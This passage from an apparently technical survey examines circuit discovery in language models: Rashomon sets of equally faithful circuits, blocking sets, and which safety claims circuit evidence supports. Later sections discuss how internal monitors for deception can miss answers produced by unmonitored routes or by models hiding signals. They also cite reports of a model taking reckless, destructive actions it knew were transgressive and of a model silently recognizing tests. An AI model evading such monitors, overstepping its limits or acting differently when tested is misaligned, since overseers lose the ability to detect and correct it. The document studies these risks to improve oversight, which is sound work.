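R(ε) = {f in F : loss(f) ≤ loss(f_ref) + ε}

Here F is the class of models under consideration, and f_ref is a reference model that the analyst chooses in advance. The set contains every model in the class whose expected loss is at most ε above the reference model's.

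They then measure how much each model in the set relies on a variable by scrambling that variable and dividing the new loss by the original loss. A reliance of 1 means scrambling doesn't change the loss, and 2 means it doubles the loss. The lowest and highest values across the set give the range of the variable's importance.

Their main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. They could not inspect its formula, so they studied models that predict its scores from the records of defendants in one Florida county. The tolerance ε was about 10% of the loss.

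| Variables scrambled | Reliance of the reference model | Range across the Rashomon set |
|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 |
| Age, prior convictions, and whether the charge is a felony | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 |

Scrambling race and sex raises the reference model's loss by 9%. For another model that predicts almost as well, the increase could be 56%. But every good model relies more on the second group of variables than on race and sex, because the lowest value for the second group, 1.77, is above the highest value for the first, 1.56. That comparison is less secure after allowing for sampling error, because the ranges widen to 1.00–1.73 for race and sex and 1.62–3.96 for the second group, and now overlap. The comparison also applies to COMPAS itself only if the class contains a good model that relies on these variables as much as COMPAS does.

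When variables are redundant, good models differ widely in how much they rely on each one. For example, if age and accumulated wealth are closely correlated, a model that predicts promotions can use either one, so some good models will rely heavily on wealth and others hardly at all.

### Equal on the test, different elsewhere

The choice between equally good models matters when the data changes. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. The team trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in random seed. On ordinary test images, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images,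 it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on altered ones.

They also give a simple example from epidemiology. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. The pairs β = 0.3, D = 5 and β = 0.15, D = 20 both give a growth rate of 0.1 per day, so they fit the early case counts equally well. But in the standard epidemic model, infections peak at about 6% of the population with the first pair and about 30% with the second. Measuring how long patients stay infectious would show which pair is right, but collecting more early case counts would not.

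### The set of good circuits

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* describes a shift in interpretability research from looking for one minimal circuit to characterizing whole families of valid ones. The Rashomon set gives a precise way to do this. We hold the model fixed and let the candidates be its circuits. Let E be the set of all the model's edges and let ℓ(C) be the faithfulness loss of circuit C, such as the distance between its faithfulness score and 1. The circuit Rashomon set is then

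R(ε) = {C ⊆ E : ℓ(C) ≤ ε}

With ε = 0.15, the Rashomon set contains every circuit with a faithfulness between 0.85 and 1.15. The full model is the reference and has a loss of 0, so the set always has at least one member.

The core is the set of edges that appear in every member, and the union is the set of edges that appear in at least one. An edge's importance within a member is the increase in loss from ablating that edge while the rest of the circuit stays intact. If the member doesn't contain the edge, its importance there is 0. The edge's importance range runs from the lowest of these values to the highest. (This uses subtraction where Fisher and colleagues divide, because the full model's loss of 0 would make the ratio undefined.)

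The union is useless without a further restriction, because the full model is a member and contains every edge. One solution is to count only minimal circuits, meaning members that contain no smaller member. This leaves the core unchanged, since every member contains a minimal one. Another is to limit the number of edges per circuit, but a limit can make an edge look essential when it isn't. If the only alternative to edge *a* is a route with three edges, a limit of two excludes that route and puts *a* in the core.

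Suppose a component needs signal c and at least one of signals a and b, so that its output is c × min(1, a + b). Every working circuit contains c, and ablating c always raises the loss from 0 to 1, so its range is [1, 1]. The range for a is [0, 1], because a is essential in a circuit without b but makes no difference in a circuit with both.

This range accounts for some of the disagreement between methods. EAP scores edge a with b present and gets 0, whereas ACDC gets 1 if it has already removed b. Both scores are correct, but they describe a in different members of the set.

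### Sufficient circuits and blocking sets

A sufficient circuit is any member of R(ε). A blocking set is a set of edges that includes at least one edge from every sufficient circuit, so removing the set disables them all. The two-input gates show how blocking sets differ from sufficient circuits.

| What the output needs | Minimal sufficient circuits | Minimal blocking sets | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
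| a or b | {a}, {b} | {a, b} | empty |
| a and b | {a, b} | {a}, {b} | a, b |
| c, and either a or b | {a, c}, {b, c} | {c}, {a, b} | c |

A complete list of the minimal sufficient circuits determines the minimal blocking sets, and vice versa. In the last row, the minimal sets that contain at least one edge from each of {a, c} and {b, c} are {c} and {a, b}. Applying the same rule to {c} and {a, b} gives {a, c} and {b, c} again. An edge belongs to the core exactly when it forms a blocking set by itself.

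Engineers use the same duality to study how systems fail. A minimal cut set is a smallest combination of failures that causes a breakdown, and a minimal path set is a smallest group of working parts that prevents one. *Trust a Few* (2026) traces the mathematics to Reiter's theory of diagnosis, which identifies a system's faulty parts. It also notes that finding the smallest set that shares a member with every set on a list is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Hadad and colleagues use this duality to find circuits with stronger guarantees of minimality.

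No one has a complete list of a language model's sufficient circuits, so researchers have to learn about blocking sets by removing edges. This requires assuming monotonicity, meaning that adding edges to a sufficient circuit never makes it insufficient. If monotonicity holds and removing set B breaks the model, B must be a blocking set, because any sufficient circuit that survived the removal would still work with the other remaining edges added, and the model would not have broken.

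Hadad and colleagues give an example where monotonicity fails. Several components feed an XOR, and the correct output is the input x₂. The first component supplies x₂, while the second and third both supply x₁. The first component alone gives the right answer. Adding the second makes the answer wrong, and adding the third corrects it because the two copies of x₁ cancel out. If these three components were the whole model, removing the third would break it, so the third would look like a blocking set. It would not be one, because the first component would still be a sufficient circuit on its own.

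Real models can violate monotonicity too. GPT-2 small's IOI circuit has heads that lower the right answer's logit, so a faithful circuit may stop being faithful when one of them is added. Researchers need to test for monotonicity before treating a broken model as proof that no working circuit remains.

The opposite result, where the model still works without an edge, needs no such assumption. The rest of the model is then a sufficient circuit that excludes the edge, so the edge isn't in the core. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports 11 edges shared by 20 IOI circuits, but removing any one of the three most important barely affected the full model. By the paper's own test, which is whether the model chooses the right name, none of those three edges is in the core unless the analyst limits the size of the circuit.

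### Asserting only what every member shares

If several circuits are equally acceptable, an analyst has no basis for a claim that is true of only some of them. A cautious rule is therefore to assert only what holds for every member of the Rashomon set. *Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) applies this rule to feature attributions, which score how much each input variable contributed to a prediction. Its motto is "only consider statements on which all models with good performance agree".

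They demonstrate the problem with five neural networks trained on artificial data. By design, variables x₁ and x₂ matter equally at the examined point, and x₄ has no effect. Four of the networks gave x₂ more importance than x₁, and one did the opposite. Averaging the networks also put x₂ first, which is wrong. The one exception had the second-lowest test error of the five, so it could not be dismissed as a poor model.

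Under the consensus rule, the order of x₁ and x₂ remains undecided. The analyst can still assert that both matter more than x₃, and that x₃ matters more than x₄, since all five networks agree on this. Laberge and colleagues prove that any ordering their method produces also appears in the rankings from two common ways of averaging, so the consensus rule can omit orderings found in those rankings but can't reverse them.

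A more basic weakness of averaging is that it rarely gives the right answer when contradictory causal models all fit the data, as D'Amour (2021) observes in *Revisiting Rashomon*. The same applies to the circuits {a} and {b}, where each edge has an importance of 1 in one circuit and 0 in the other, so the average of 0.5 describes neither.

The consensus rule may leave the analyst with few claims. For an OR gate, the analyst can assert neither that the model needs a nor that it needs b. But the analyst can still assert that every working circuit contains a or b, which is equivalent to saying that {a, b} is a blocking set. The analyst can therefore sometimes make a claim even when the core is empty. Claims about heads or stages of the computation can also hold for every member when claims about single edges do not, although they explain less.

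Another problem is that any one circuit in the set can break unanimity, so the rule is only as good as the test for membership. A test that is too lenient admits circuits that work by a shortcut, and these can rule out a true claim about how the model normally works. If the test is too strict, it can exclude a genuine alternative, and the analyst will claim too much.

### One model that researchers can experiment on

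Rashomon theory concerns different models of the same data, whereas competing circuits are different explanations of the same model. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Rudin points out that the Rashomon effect would leave statisticians unable to determine which model generated their data. Interpretability researchers have the model that generated theirs, so they can record its signals, change them, and check whether a circuit behaves the same way alone as it does inside the intact model.

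Each of these experiments can add a condition for membership and shrink the set, much as measuring the infectious period can rule out some models of an epidemic. For example, the three-edge IOI circuit passes a lenient accuracy test but would probably fail if its signals also had to match those in a normal run. A large Rashomon set of circuits may therefore show only that the researchers have used weak criteria.

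*Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that when many models predict well, there is more likely to be a simple one that people can understand. A hospital could then use that model in place of a complicated one. A large set of circuits doesn't offer the same benefit, because choosing the simplest circuit doesn't change how the language model works. Researchers would still need evidence that the model uses that circuit.

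A model can run two circuits at once, whereas two equations with different variables cannot both be the formula that generated a dataset. If both circuits are sufficient, asking which one is correct may be a mistake.

### How the tolerance changes the core

The members of R(ε) depend on the analyst's choice of tolerance, metric and ablation. Raising ε can only add members, so the core can only shrink or stay the same. Suppose three edges contribute 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of the model's logit difference, and their contributions are additive.

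| Tolerance ε | Sufficient circuits, by the contributions they keep | Core |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | all three | all three edges |
| 0.25 | all three; 0.5 + 0.3 | 0.5 and 0.3 |
| 0.35 | all three; 0.5 + 0.3; 0.5 + 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.50 | all three; every pair; 0.5 alone | empty |

None of these edges is a backup for another, yet the core disappears at a tolerance of 0.50. A small core at a large tolerance is therefore weak evidence of redundancy. An edge can also enter the core by a narrow margin. If ablating it raises the loss from 0.14 to 0.16, it may be essential at ε = 0.15, but its importance is only 0.02. This is visible in the importance range but not in a list of core edges.

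Sometimes the Rashomon set stays the same across a range of tolerances. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) selected such a set from 85 models that predict house prices. The set grew to 16 models at a tolerance of about 10% of the best error and still had 16 at 15%. Circuit researchers could look for a similar plateau.

Edge Pruning's circuits were more similar under stricter matching, which suggests that the choice of metric can matter just as much. The choice of ablation can matter as much too. In the X-Proportion model, the edge that carries positional information is essential under zero ablation but unnecessary under resampling. The graph is also a choice. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* kept the trained model fixed and varied whether the graph merged or separated the query and key inputs to attention.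 Two such graphs have different possible edges, so their circuits come from different sets.

### Circuits that the methods never find

Researchers see only the members of a Rashomon set that their methods return, and these are not a random sample. The usual attribution procedure returns one circuit for each dataset and, as *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* notes, cannot return more. Learned masks favor small circuits, and an overlap penalty favors unusual ones.

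A shared edge is therefore weaker evidence than it may appear. The edges common to a sample of sufficient circuits include the whole core, but they may also include edges that some unsampled sufficient circuit lacks. If 20 independent runs of one method all contain an edge, an analyst can be 95% confident that at least 86% of that method's circuits contain it. This bound does not cover circuits that the method cannot find. D'Amour and colleagues similarly warn that retraining with new seeds is a conservative check, not a full exploration of the good models.

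The union has the opposite problem, because a method can return edges that no minimal circuit needs. Hadad and colleagues show that a search that removes one edge at a time can stop at a circuit from which no single edge can be removed, even though two could be removed together. In their XOR example, the search can stop at the circuit with x₂ and two copies of x₁. Both copies are unnecessary, but removing just one breaks the circuit.

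Explanations can also agree or disagree because of the method that produced them. Spieker and colleagues used two tools, SHAP and LIME, to explain the house-price models. With SHAP, pairs of models had different top variables in 10% of comparisons. In 76% of those cases, the models' actual responses to changes in the variables did not support the difference. LIME almost always gave every model the same top variable, and the researchers could not tell whether this was a real property of the models or an effect of the tool.

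The same caution applies to circuits that share many components. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the components that recurred across a task's prompts mattered more than a random set of the same size, but unrelated tasks also depended on them. So an edge can be in a task's core without being specific to that task.

A small dataset can let circuits into the Rashomon set that don't belong there. A circuit that is right on 80% of prompts has about an 11% chance of getting ten out of ten, so a search through thousands of candidates could return many such circuits. Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023), in *Can we Agree?*, found a related effect in models for tabular data. Explanations from different good models varied widely when the models had fewer than 128 training examples, and agreed more as the number grew. More prompts should likewise remove circuits that passed by luck, but not genuine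 alternatives.

### Testing members on new prompts

Circuits that agree on every test prompt may still give different answers on new ones. In IOI, for example, a circuit that favors the first name might give the same answers as one that detects the repeated name until researchers reverse the order of the names. D'Amour recommends testing models this way and stating more precisely what they must do.

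These tests are easier to run on circuits than on ordinary predictive models. Choosing between two image classifiers that disagree about a pixelated photograph requires knowing what the photograph shows. If two circuits disagree on a prompt, researchers can run the full model on it and see which circuit matches the model's output. They don't need to know the correct answer, because a faithful circuit should reproduce the model's mistakes too.

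However, when a circuit fails on new prompts, it may never have captured the mechanism behind the original behavior, or the model may use a different mechanism on the new prompts. Researchers could distinguish these cases by running an interchange test on the original prompts. If the full model's answer changes as the circuit predicts, the circuit may be a good explanation of the model's behavior on those prompts, even though it doesn't apply to the new ones.

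## Which safety claims survive

An analyst can use the same circuit to support very different safety claims. Suppose a circuit accounts for a model's deceptive answers on a set of test prompts. A modest claim is that the circuit's edges can produce a deceptive answer. A much stronger claim is that the model cannot deceive anyone without them. If another method finds a circuit that shares few of those edges, the result casts doubt on the stronger claim but not on the modest one.

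| Claim | What one faithful circuit shows | Effect of a second circuit with few shared edges | What would support the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| This subgraph can produce the behavior | Supports it, for the ablation and metric used | None | The same result under other ablations and on new prompts |
| The behavior is located here | Only that one working circuit is here | Contradicts it, unless the important parts are shared | The same location from several methods and varied datasets |
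| This component is necessary | Does not support it | Casts doubt on it if the second circuit lacks the component | Ablating the component in the full model |
| Removing this circuit removes the behavior | Does not support it | Suggests that another route may remain | Removing the circuit and testing the behavior directly |
| Watching this circuit will catch the behavior | Does not support it | Suggests a route that the monitor may miss | Detection rates on cases that use different routes |
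| No mechanism for the behavior exists | Cannot support it | Shows that a search can overlook working circuits | Searches that reliably find planted mechanisms, plus behavioral tests |
| The model computes the answer by this algorithm | Weak support | Leaves it open, since both circuits may use the algorithm | Interchange tests at intermediate stages |

### One route or every route

The claims differ in how many routes they cover, where a route is any circuit that can produce the behavior. One working example is enough to prove that a subgraph can produce it. The claims about removal, monitoring and absence are harder to prove because they cover every route:

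- **Removal:** every route uses at least one of the removed edges.
- **Monitoring:** every route the model might take changes the watched signals enough to raise the alarm.
- **Absence:** every possible subgraph fails to produce the behavior.

A single faithful circuit cannot establish any of these claims, however high its score. The toy model with two identical sub-circuits still performs the task after an analyst deletes C₁, and a monitor that covers only C₁ would then detect nothing. The removal claim requires the deleted edges to form a blocking set, which the edges in C₁ do not.

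A claim that a component is necessary also covers every route to the behavior, because it is true only if the behavior fails without that component. But it is much easier to test, since the analyst can ablate the component in the full model. By that test, no single edge of the three-edge IOI circuit is necessary. The test can understate what a component normally does, because other components may compensate for its removal, as in the hydra effect.

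A claim that removing a circuit disables a behavior can hold even if a second circuit also explains that behavior. For example, removing either of the two low-overlap IOI circuits from GPT-2 small reduced its accuracy to about chance, even though most of the other circuit was still in place. Low overlap is a reason to test such a claim by removing the circuit.

An analyst who tests the full model after the removal does not need to list every circuit, because the behavior will reappear if any remaining route works on the test prompts. If the behavior appears on none of 3,000 randomly chosen prompts, the analyst can be 95% confident that it would appear on fewer than about 0.1% of prompts of the same kind. This result does not apply to other kinds of prompts or to the model after further training.

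### Whether safety has a location

Some proposed safeguards depend on knowing where a behavior is located. For example, if one part of a model were responsible for refusing harmful requests, a developer could freeze that part while customers retrained the rest. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests whether methods for finding such "safety regions" give consistent results. These regions are sets of weights, neurons or layers rather than edges, but the same question applies to circuits.

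The study tested four published methods, one of which has two scoring rules, SNIP and Wanda. For each method, it used ten datasets of harmful requests to find ten regions, one per dataset. It measured their overlap by dividing the number of parts in all ten regions by the number in at least one. It then removed from every region the parts that the same method scored as important for ordinary requests, and measured the overlap again. The models came from several families, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen, and had up to 13 billion parameters.

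| Method | What it selects | Overlap of ten regions | Overlap without parts used for ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Weights with the most effect on the loss | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Weights with the most effect on a layer's output | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Rows or columns of weights | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Weights in small matrices added during fine-tuning | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |
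| SafeLayer | A run of consecutive layers | Could not identify | Could not identify |

The scores in the third column measure overlap across all ten regions, which cannot exceed the overlap of the least similar pair. They therefore look low beside the average pairwise overlaps that researchers usually report for circuits, but the two measures are not comparable. At SNIP's lowest score, 0.28, at least 28% of the weights in every region appear in all ten.

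The last column is stronger evidence against the idea of a safety region. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, SafeNeuron's overlap fell from 0.62 to 0.16. Suppose the ten regions contain 100 different neurons, and 62 of them are common to all ten. Even if only shared neurons were removed, about 55 of the 62 would have to go to bring the overlap down to 0.16, since (62 − 55) / (100 − 55) is about 0.16. Nearly nine tenths of the stable part of the region was therefore also important for ordinary requests. A developer who froze that part to protect safety would also freeze many neurons that the model uses for other tasks.

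The results also show that similar datasets can make the overlap look more stable than it is. Nine of the ten datasets came from the same source, and the tenth was the one the method's designers had used. When Li and colleagues added datasets one at a time for SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the overlap seemed to settle, and the last of the nine similar datasets reduced it by only 3.3%. When they put the designers' dataset last instead, it reduced the overlap by 23.7%.

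Li and colleagues compared datasets within each method, so their figures do not measure disagreement between methods. They also measured which parts the regions share, and two regions with few shared parts might still work equally well as safeguards. Li and colleagues report that two earlier studies found that freezing a safety region preserved refusals during later training, while a third found that it did not protect against harmful fine-tuning. They present their own results as a diagnosis of inconsistency, not as proof that the methods are ineffective.

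A claim about roughly where a mechanism is may survive when a claim about its exact location does not. SafeLayer first looks for the range of middle layers where the model begins to respond differently to harmful and harmless requests, then narrows this range to specific layers. Li and colleagues found the first stage consistent across ten datasets but could not reproduce the second. Even rough locations need checking, since Mahale's analyses of one model gave conflicting results about whether the IOI circuit was mainly in early or late layers.

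### Whether the right location makes an edit succeed

Model editing can test claims about where a model stores a fact. If a method has found the right place, changing the weights there should be the best way to change the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of activation patching that adds noise to the subject of a sentence and then restores the clean signals in a few neighboring layers. They then replaced the fact with a false one using ROME, which changes the weights of a single MLP layer.

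Tracing results were almost no help in predicting which edits would succeed. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. At the layer where researchers usually apply ROME, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (correlation of −0.13).

One reason may be that ROME succeeded at almost every layer tested. Its average score was 99% at the usual layer and above 96% at every other layer except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. This is also a problem for the claim about location, because it means that edits at many layers can change the answer. Hase and colleagues tried four variants of the editing task. In one, designed to match the tracing procedure, tracing helped predict success, but the choice of layer predicted it much better.

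### Whether the right location makes an edit last

Changing a model's answer is easier than removing the information behind it. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argued that methods such as causal tracing and attribution patching favor components near the end of the computation, which turn a fact the model has already retrieved into an answer. Editing those components could leave the fact available by another route. They therefore compared these methods with a manual search for the earlier MLP layers where the fact first appears in the model's internal signals.

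Researchers edited three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to give the wrong sport for certain athletes, then retrained them on the correct sports for half of those athletes. If the edit had removed the underlying knowledge, this retraining should not restore the correct answers for the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten answers after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the fact-lookup layers.

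Other tests had similar results. Only the edits to the fact-lookup layers carried over well to multiple-choice questions about the athletes. After edits guided by causal tracing, a simple classifier could still read the original sport from the models' early layers almost perfectly. However, the relearning result comes from only one of Guo and colleagues' tasks. On the others, the forgotten facts were either too easy or too hard to relearn, whichever components were edited.

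The main weakness of this research is that no one knows for certain where an ordinary model stores a fact. Two later studies solved this problem by choosing the location in advance, and their conclusions seem at first to conflict.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, used questions about fictional authors. They trained a model on the facts it should keep. They then taught it the facts it would later have to forget, changing only a random 10% of the vectors that MLP neurons write to the residual stream. Finally, they tried to remove those facts by changing either the same 10% or a different random 10%.

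Editing the correct region had no clear advantage. With one unlearning method on a Llama model, the score for the trade-off between forgetting and keeping knowledge was 0.619 for the correct region and 0.625 for the other. Lee and colleagues made 16 comparisons across four unlearning methods, two models and two measures, and none showed a statistically significant difference. The differences they observed were small, though with only five random seeds they could have missed a small effect. The other region could also be trained to imitate the MLP outputs of a model that had never learned the facts.

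In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) found that the right location does matter. They split invented personal records, such as email addresses, into six groups and assigned each group to its own random 5% of the weights. The model was meant to forget three groups and keep the other three. They then measured how closely each unlearning method's changes matched the weights that held the records to be forgotten. A score of 0.5 means the changes were targeted no better than chance, and 1 means they were targeted perfectly.

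The best existing method, SimNPO, scored only 0.515, even though the model's answers suggested that it had forgotten the email addresses. An "oracle" method, which was given the correct weights in advance, scored 0.915. After further training on other records, the oracle's model leaked the fewest forgotten email addresses. But SimNPO resisted leaks of phone numbers and driver's license numbers just as well as the oracle, and in one test a poorly targeted method leaked nothing.

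These results are compatible, because Lee and colleagues measured how well models forgot some knowledge and kept the rest immediately after unlearning, while Boglioni and colleagues also tested whether the forgetting lasted. Many sets of weights may be able to suppress an answer, but fewer may allow it to be removed lastingly. The *LACUNA* comparison doesn't isolate the effect of location, though, because the oracle also used a different training objective from the existing methods. A better test would run the oracle's procedure on the correct weights and on an equally large random set, then retrain both models and compare what they recover.

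Suppression also seems common when nobody deliberately planted the knowledge in the model. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) identified vectors in two models' weights that encode particular concepts. Existing unlearning methods hardly changed these vectors, but directly ablating the vectors removed the associated knowledge. This is evidence that localization can help remove knowledge, provided the researcher checks the result.

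Testing a model only in the language used for unlearning can show that the answers have disappeared in that language, but not that the knowledge is gone. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) extended the benchmark of fictional authors to five languages. Forgetting in one language carried over unevenly to the others, and most strongly to languages that were related or shared its script. A single adjustment to the models' internal signals recovered 50% of the forgotten knowledge in a Qwen model and 90% in a Gemma model.

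### When the circuit moves

A location can also go out of date. Some developers find the circuit for a skill, freeze everything else and train only the circuit, hoping to improve that skill without harming others. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption behind this on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, using Edge Pruning to find circuits repeatedly while fine-tuning the models with nothing frozen.

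The circuits changed substantially during training, even on a task where the model's accuracy was already above 85%. Edges involving attention changed more than those involving MLPs. Chen, Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit found before training poorly predicts which components the model will use afterwards. They argue that freezing everything outside such a circuit has seemed to work mainly because researchers tested it on factual knowledge, which depends more on the relatively stable MLPs.

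Some of this movement may be noise from circuit discovery, since the attention parts of the circuits also varied more between prompt samples at the same stage of training. Either way, a removal or monitoring claim about one version of a model needs a new test after the developer retrains the model.

Removing a behavior can also damage other abilities, and how much depends partly on the model. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varied only the model, keeping the data and the three unlearning algorithms the same. With every algorithm, models that represented different knowledge more separately lost less of what they were supposed to keep. A successful removal in one model is therefore weak evidence that the same procedure will be equally precise in another.

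### Whether a monitor will catch the behavior

Monitoring a model's internal signals is appealing because a model might reason deceptively without revealing it in its answers. Barez and colleagues describe systems that track signals, features or whole circuits and pause the model for human review when they detect something suspicious. The difficulties they list include deciding what to watch, avoiding false alarms, and coping with models that learn to hide the monitored signals.

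A second route to the same behavior makes the first and last of these problems worse. Suppose a model produces 1,000 deceptive answers, 900 by a monitored route and 100 by an unmonitored one. A monitor that catches 95% of cases on the monitored route catches 855 answers, or 85.5% of the total. If later training splits the answers evenly between the two routes, it catches only 475. It still catches 95% of cases on the monitored route, so retesting it on the original examples would not reveal the drop.

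A monitor based on a circuit is likely to raise false alarms when the circuit consists largely of general-purpose components, as many seem to. Such a monitor might catch 95 of every 100 deceptive answers and wrongly flag 1% of ordinary ones. If 100 answers in a million are deceptive, it will wrongly flag about 10,000 ordinary answers and correctly flag 95 deceptive ones.

To support a claim about coverage, developers would need to test the monitor on behavior that arises in several ways, including in models trained in different ways to produce it. Watching a blocking set of edges would help, but the monitor would still have to distinguish harmful activity on those edges from normal activity. It is much easier to defend a claim that the monitor catches a stated share of known cases than one that it will catch the behavior whenever it occurs.

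### Whether no mechanism exists

Circuit discovery is poorly suited to proving that a model lacks a mechanism, because it starts with prompts on which the behavior occurs. If a model deceives its users only in untested situations, researchers have no such prompts to start from. Even with suitable prompts, a method can overlook a working circuit, as EAP can when inputs are redundant. Asking the model does not solve the problem, because its reports about itself cannot establish that it has no hidden objectives, as Barez and colleagues warn.

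A search that finds nothing is more informative if the same procedure has found mechanisms known to exist. Researchers can train a hidden behavior into some models and check how often the search finds it. Suppose an analyst starts by estimating a 10% chance that a model has a hidden mechanism. If the search finds 90% of planted mechanisms but nothing in this model, the chance falls to about 1%. If it finds only 30% of them, the chance falls to about 7%. These figures assume that mechanisms that develop naturally are as easy to find as planted ones, which may be too optimistic.

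Evidence about training can also support a claim that a model lacks a capability, without identifying a circuit. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers filtered information about biological threats out of the training data for 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models still resisted acquiring the capability after 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of such material. This is good evidence that they had not just learned to hide it, although a model could still obtain the information through a tool such as a search engine.

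### How developers have used this evidence

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published some of the clearest examples of safety assessments that use evidence from a model's internals. Most of this evidence concerns something researchers found in a model, and it rarely depends on a complete circuit.

For example, the system card for Claude Mythos 5, the safety report that Anthropic published with the model in 2026, describes occasional reckless or destructive actions that the model took in pursuit of users' goals. Anthropic reports that its interpretability analyses of the model "indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive". The claim is that the information that these actions are transgressive is present in the model while it acts. Finding a second representation of this information elsewhere in the model would not contradict the claim, though researchers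 would still need to show that they had interpreted the signal correctly.

Anthropic has also looked for internal signals that a model recognizes a test without saying so. Yalvaçer explains in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that researchers found such signals in the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, then suppressed them to see whether the model's behavior changed. A change would show that the signals affect behavior. If nothing changes, the model might still recognize the test through signals that the researchers did not suppress.

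The February 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 comes closer to using circuits. Anthropic lists attribution graphs, which trace how internal features contributed to a particular output, among its practical tools for investigating the model. But it did not rely on them to rule out one of the most serious capabilities, fully automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It based that conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. Five initially said that the model could already do the job or probably could within three months, but none held that view after follow-up questions. Anthropic acknowledged that its case for ruling out this capability was weaker than for any earlier model.

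In a sabotage risk report, Anthropic uses interpretability to support the broader claim that a model was unable to undermine the tests of its own alignment. Circuits alone could not establish this because it is a claim of absence. The report lists "exploratory" interpretability work as one of several kinds of support, alongside tests of the model's ability to commit sabotage and exercises with deliberately misaligned models. This role is reasonable because different kinds of evidence are less likely to miss the same problem.

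### What a partial circuit is good for

An incomplete circuit can still be useful if researchers test the effects of intervening on it. In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) tested a circuit for refusing harmful requests this way. The circuit has three parts: attention heads that respond to a harmful word in the request, neurons that strengthen the resulting signal, and later heads that help produce the refusal. As the researchers removed more of the early heads or more of the neurons, the later heads contributed less to refusals. They compared these effects with those of removing the same number of random components.

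Without retraining the models, they then multiplied the weights that write the selected components' outputs to the residual stream. Across six models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the average share of safe responses to adversarial prompts rose from 43.2% to 69.7%. Average accuracy on four standard benchmarks fell by 1.7%.

Chu and colleagues claim that a particular change to the weights made these models safer on these tests, and they measured this directly. The claim would hold even if another method selected different heads and neurons, because it does not require finding every component involved in refusals. The result does not support a claim that the models are now safe, since about 30% of the responses were still unsafe. An automated classifier judged safety, so it would be worth checking how many of the responses it judged safe were useful refusals and how many were merely irrelevant.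 Tests with harmless requests that sound dangerous would show whether the change also causes unnecessary refusals.

Disagreement between methods can even help with this kind of work, because each circuit suggests another intervention to try. *From Latents to Wires* (2026) uses gradients to propose components for editing, then keeps only those that pass a causal test. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablates attention heads to find which ones support a capability, but distinguishes this from unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge reliably. Damaging a capability by ablating a group of heads is enough to show that they contribute to it, but showing that knowledge has been reliably removed requires much more testing.

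A monitor that watches only one of several routes to deception can also be useful if a reviewer confirms that the answers it flags are deceptive. But the developer can't treat an unflagged answer as evidence of honesty without knowing how many deceptive answers the monitor misses.

A successful intervention is weaker evidence for researchers' explanation of why it works. Chu and colleagues identified their detection heads using pairs of requests that differ by one word, such as "bomb" and "model". A head that reacts to the word "bomb" in any sentence could score as well as one that responds to harmful intent, and strengthening either might increase refusals. To tell these apart, researchers could use harmless requests that contain the word and harmful ones that don't, then swap the heads' signals between them. If the heads detect intent, moving their signals from a harmful request to a harmless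 one should make a refusal more likely, even when neither request contains an alarming word.

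## How disagreement should be reported

A published circuit usually comes from one set of choices, so readers cannot tell whether another analyst would have found the same edges. Researchers have proposed several ways to show whether other choices would give the same result. These proposals differ in what they reveal and how much extra work they take.

| What the analyst reports | What it reveals | Extra work |
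|---|---|---|
| Overlap across resampled prompts | How much the circuit depends on the sample of prompts | Rerunning discovery, perhaps 100 times |
| Results under other settings | Whether the claim needs a particular method, ablation or metric | At least one rerun for most settings |
| A score for every edge | Which edges only just got into the circuit | Almost none for attribution methods |
| A consensus circuit | Which edges several methods favor | One run per method and a new faithfulness test |
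| Statistical tests | Whether the circuit beats random ones and has spare edges | Hundreds or thousands of ablations |
| A specification curve | How the conclusion varies across combinations of choices | Possibly more than 1,000 discovery runs |

### Stability and sensitivity

Méloux and colleagues recommend publishing every circuit with two figures from bootstrap resampling: the average overlap between the resampled circuits and the coefficient of variation of their error (the standard deviation divided by the mean). If the circuits disagree with the model on 20% of prompts on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the coefficient is 0.25. Both figures are useful because circuits can have different edges and still work equally well.

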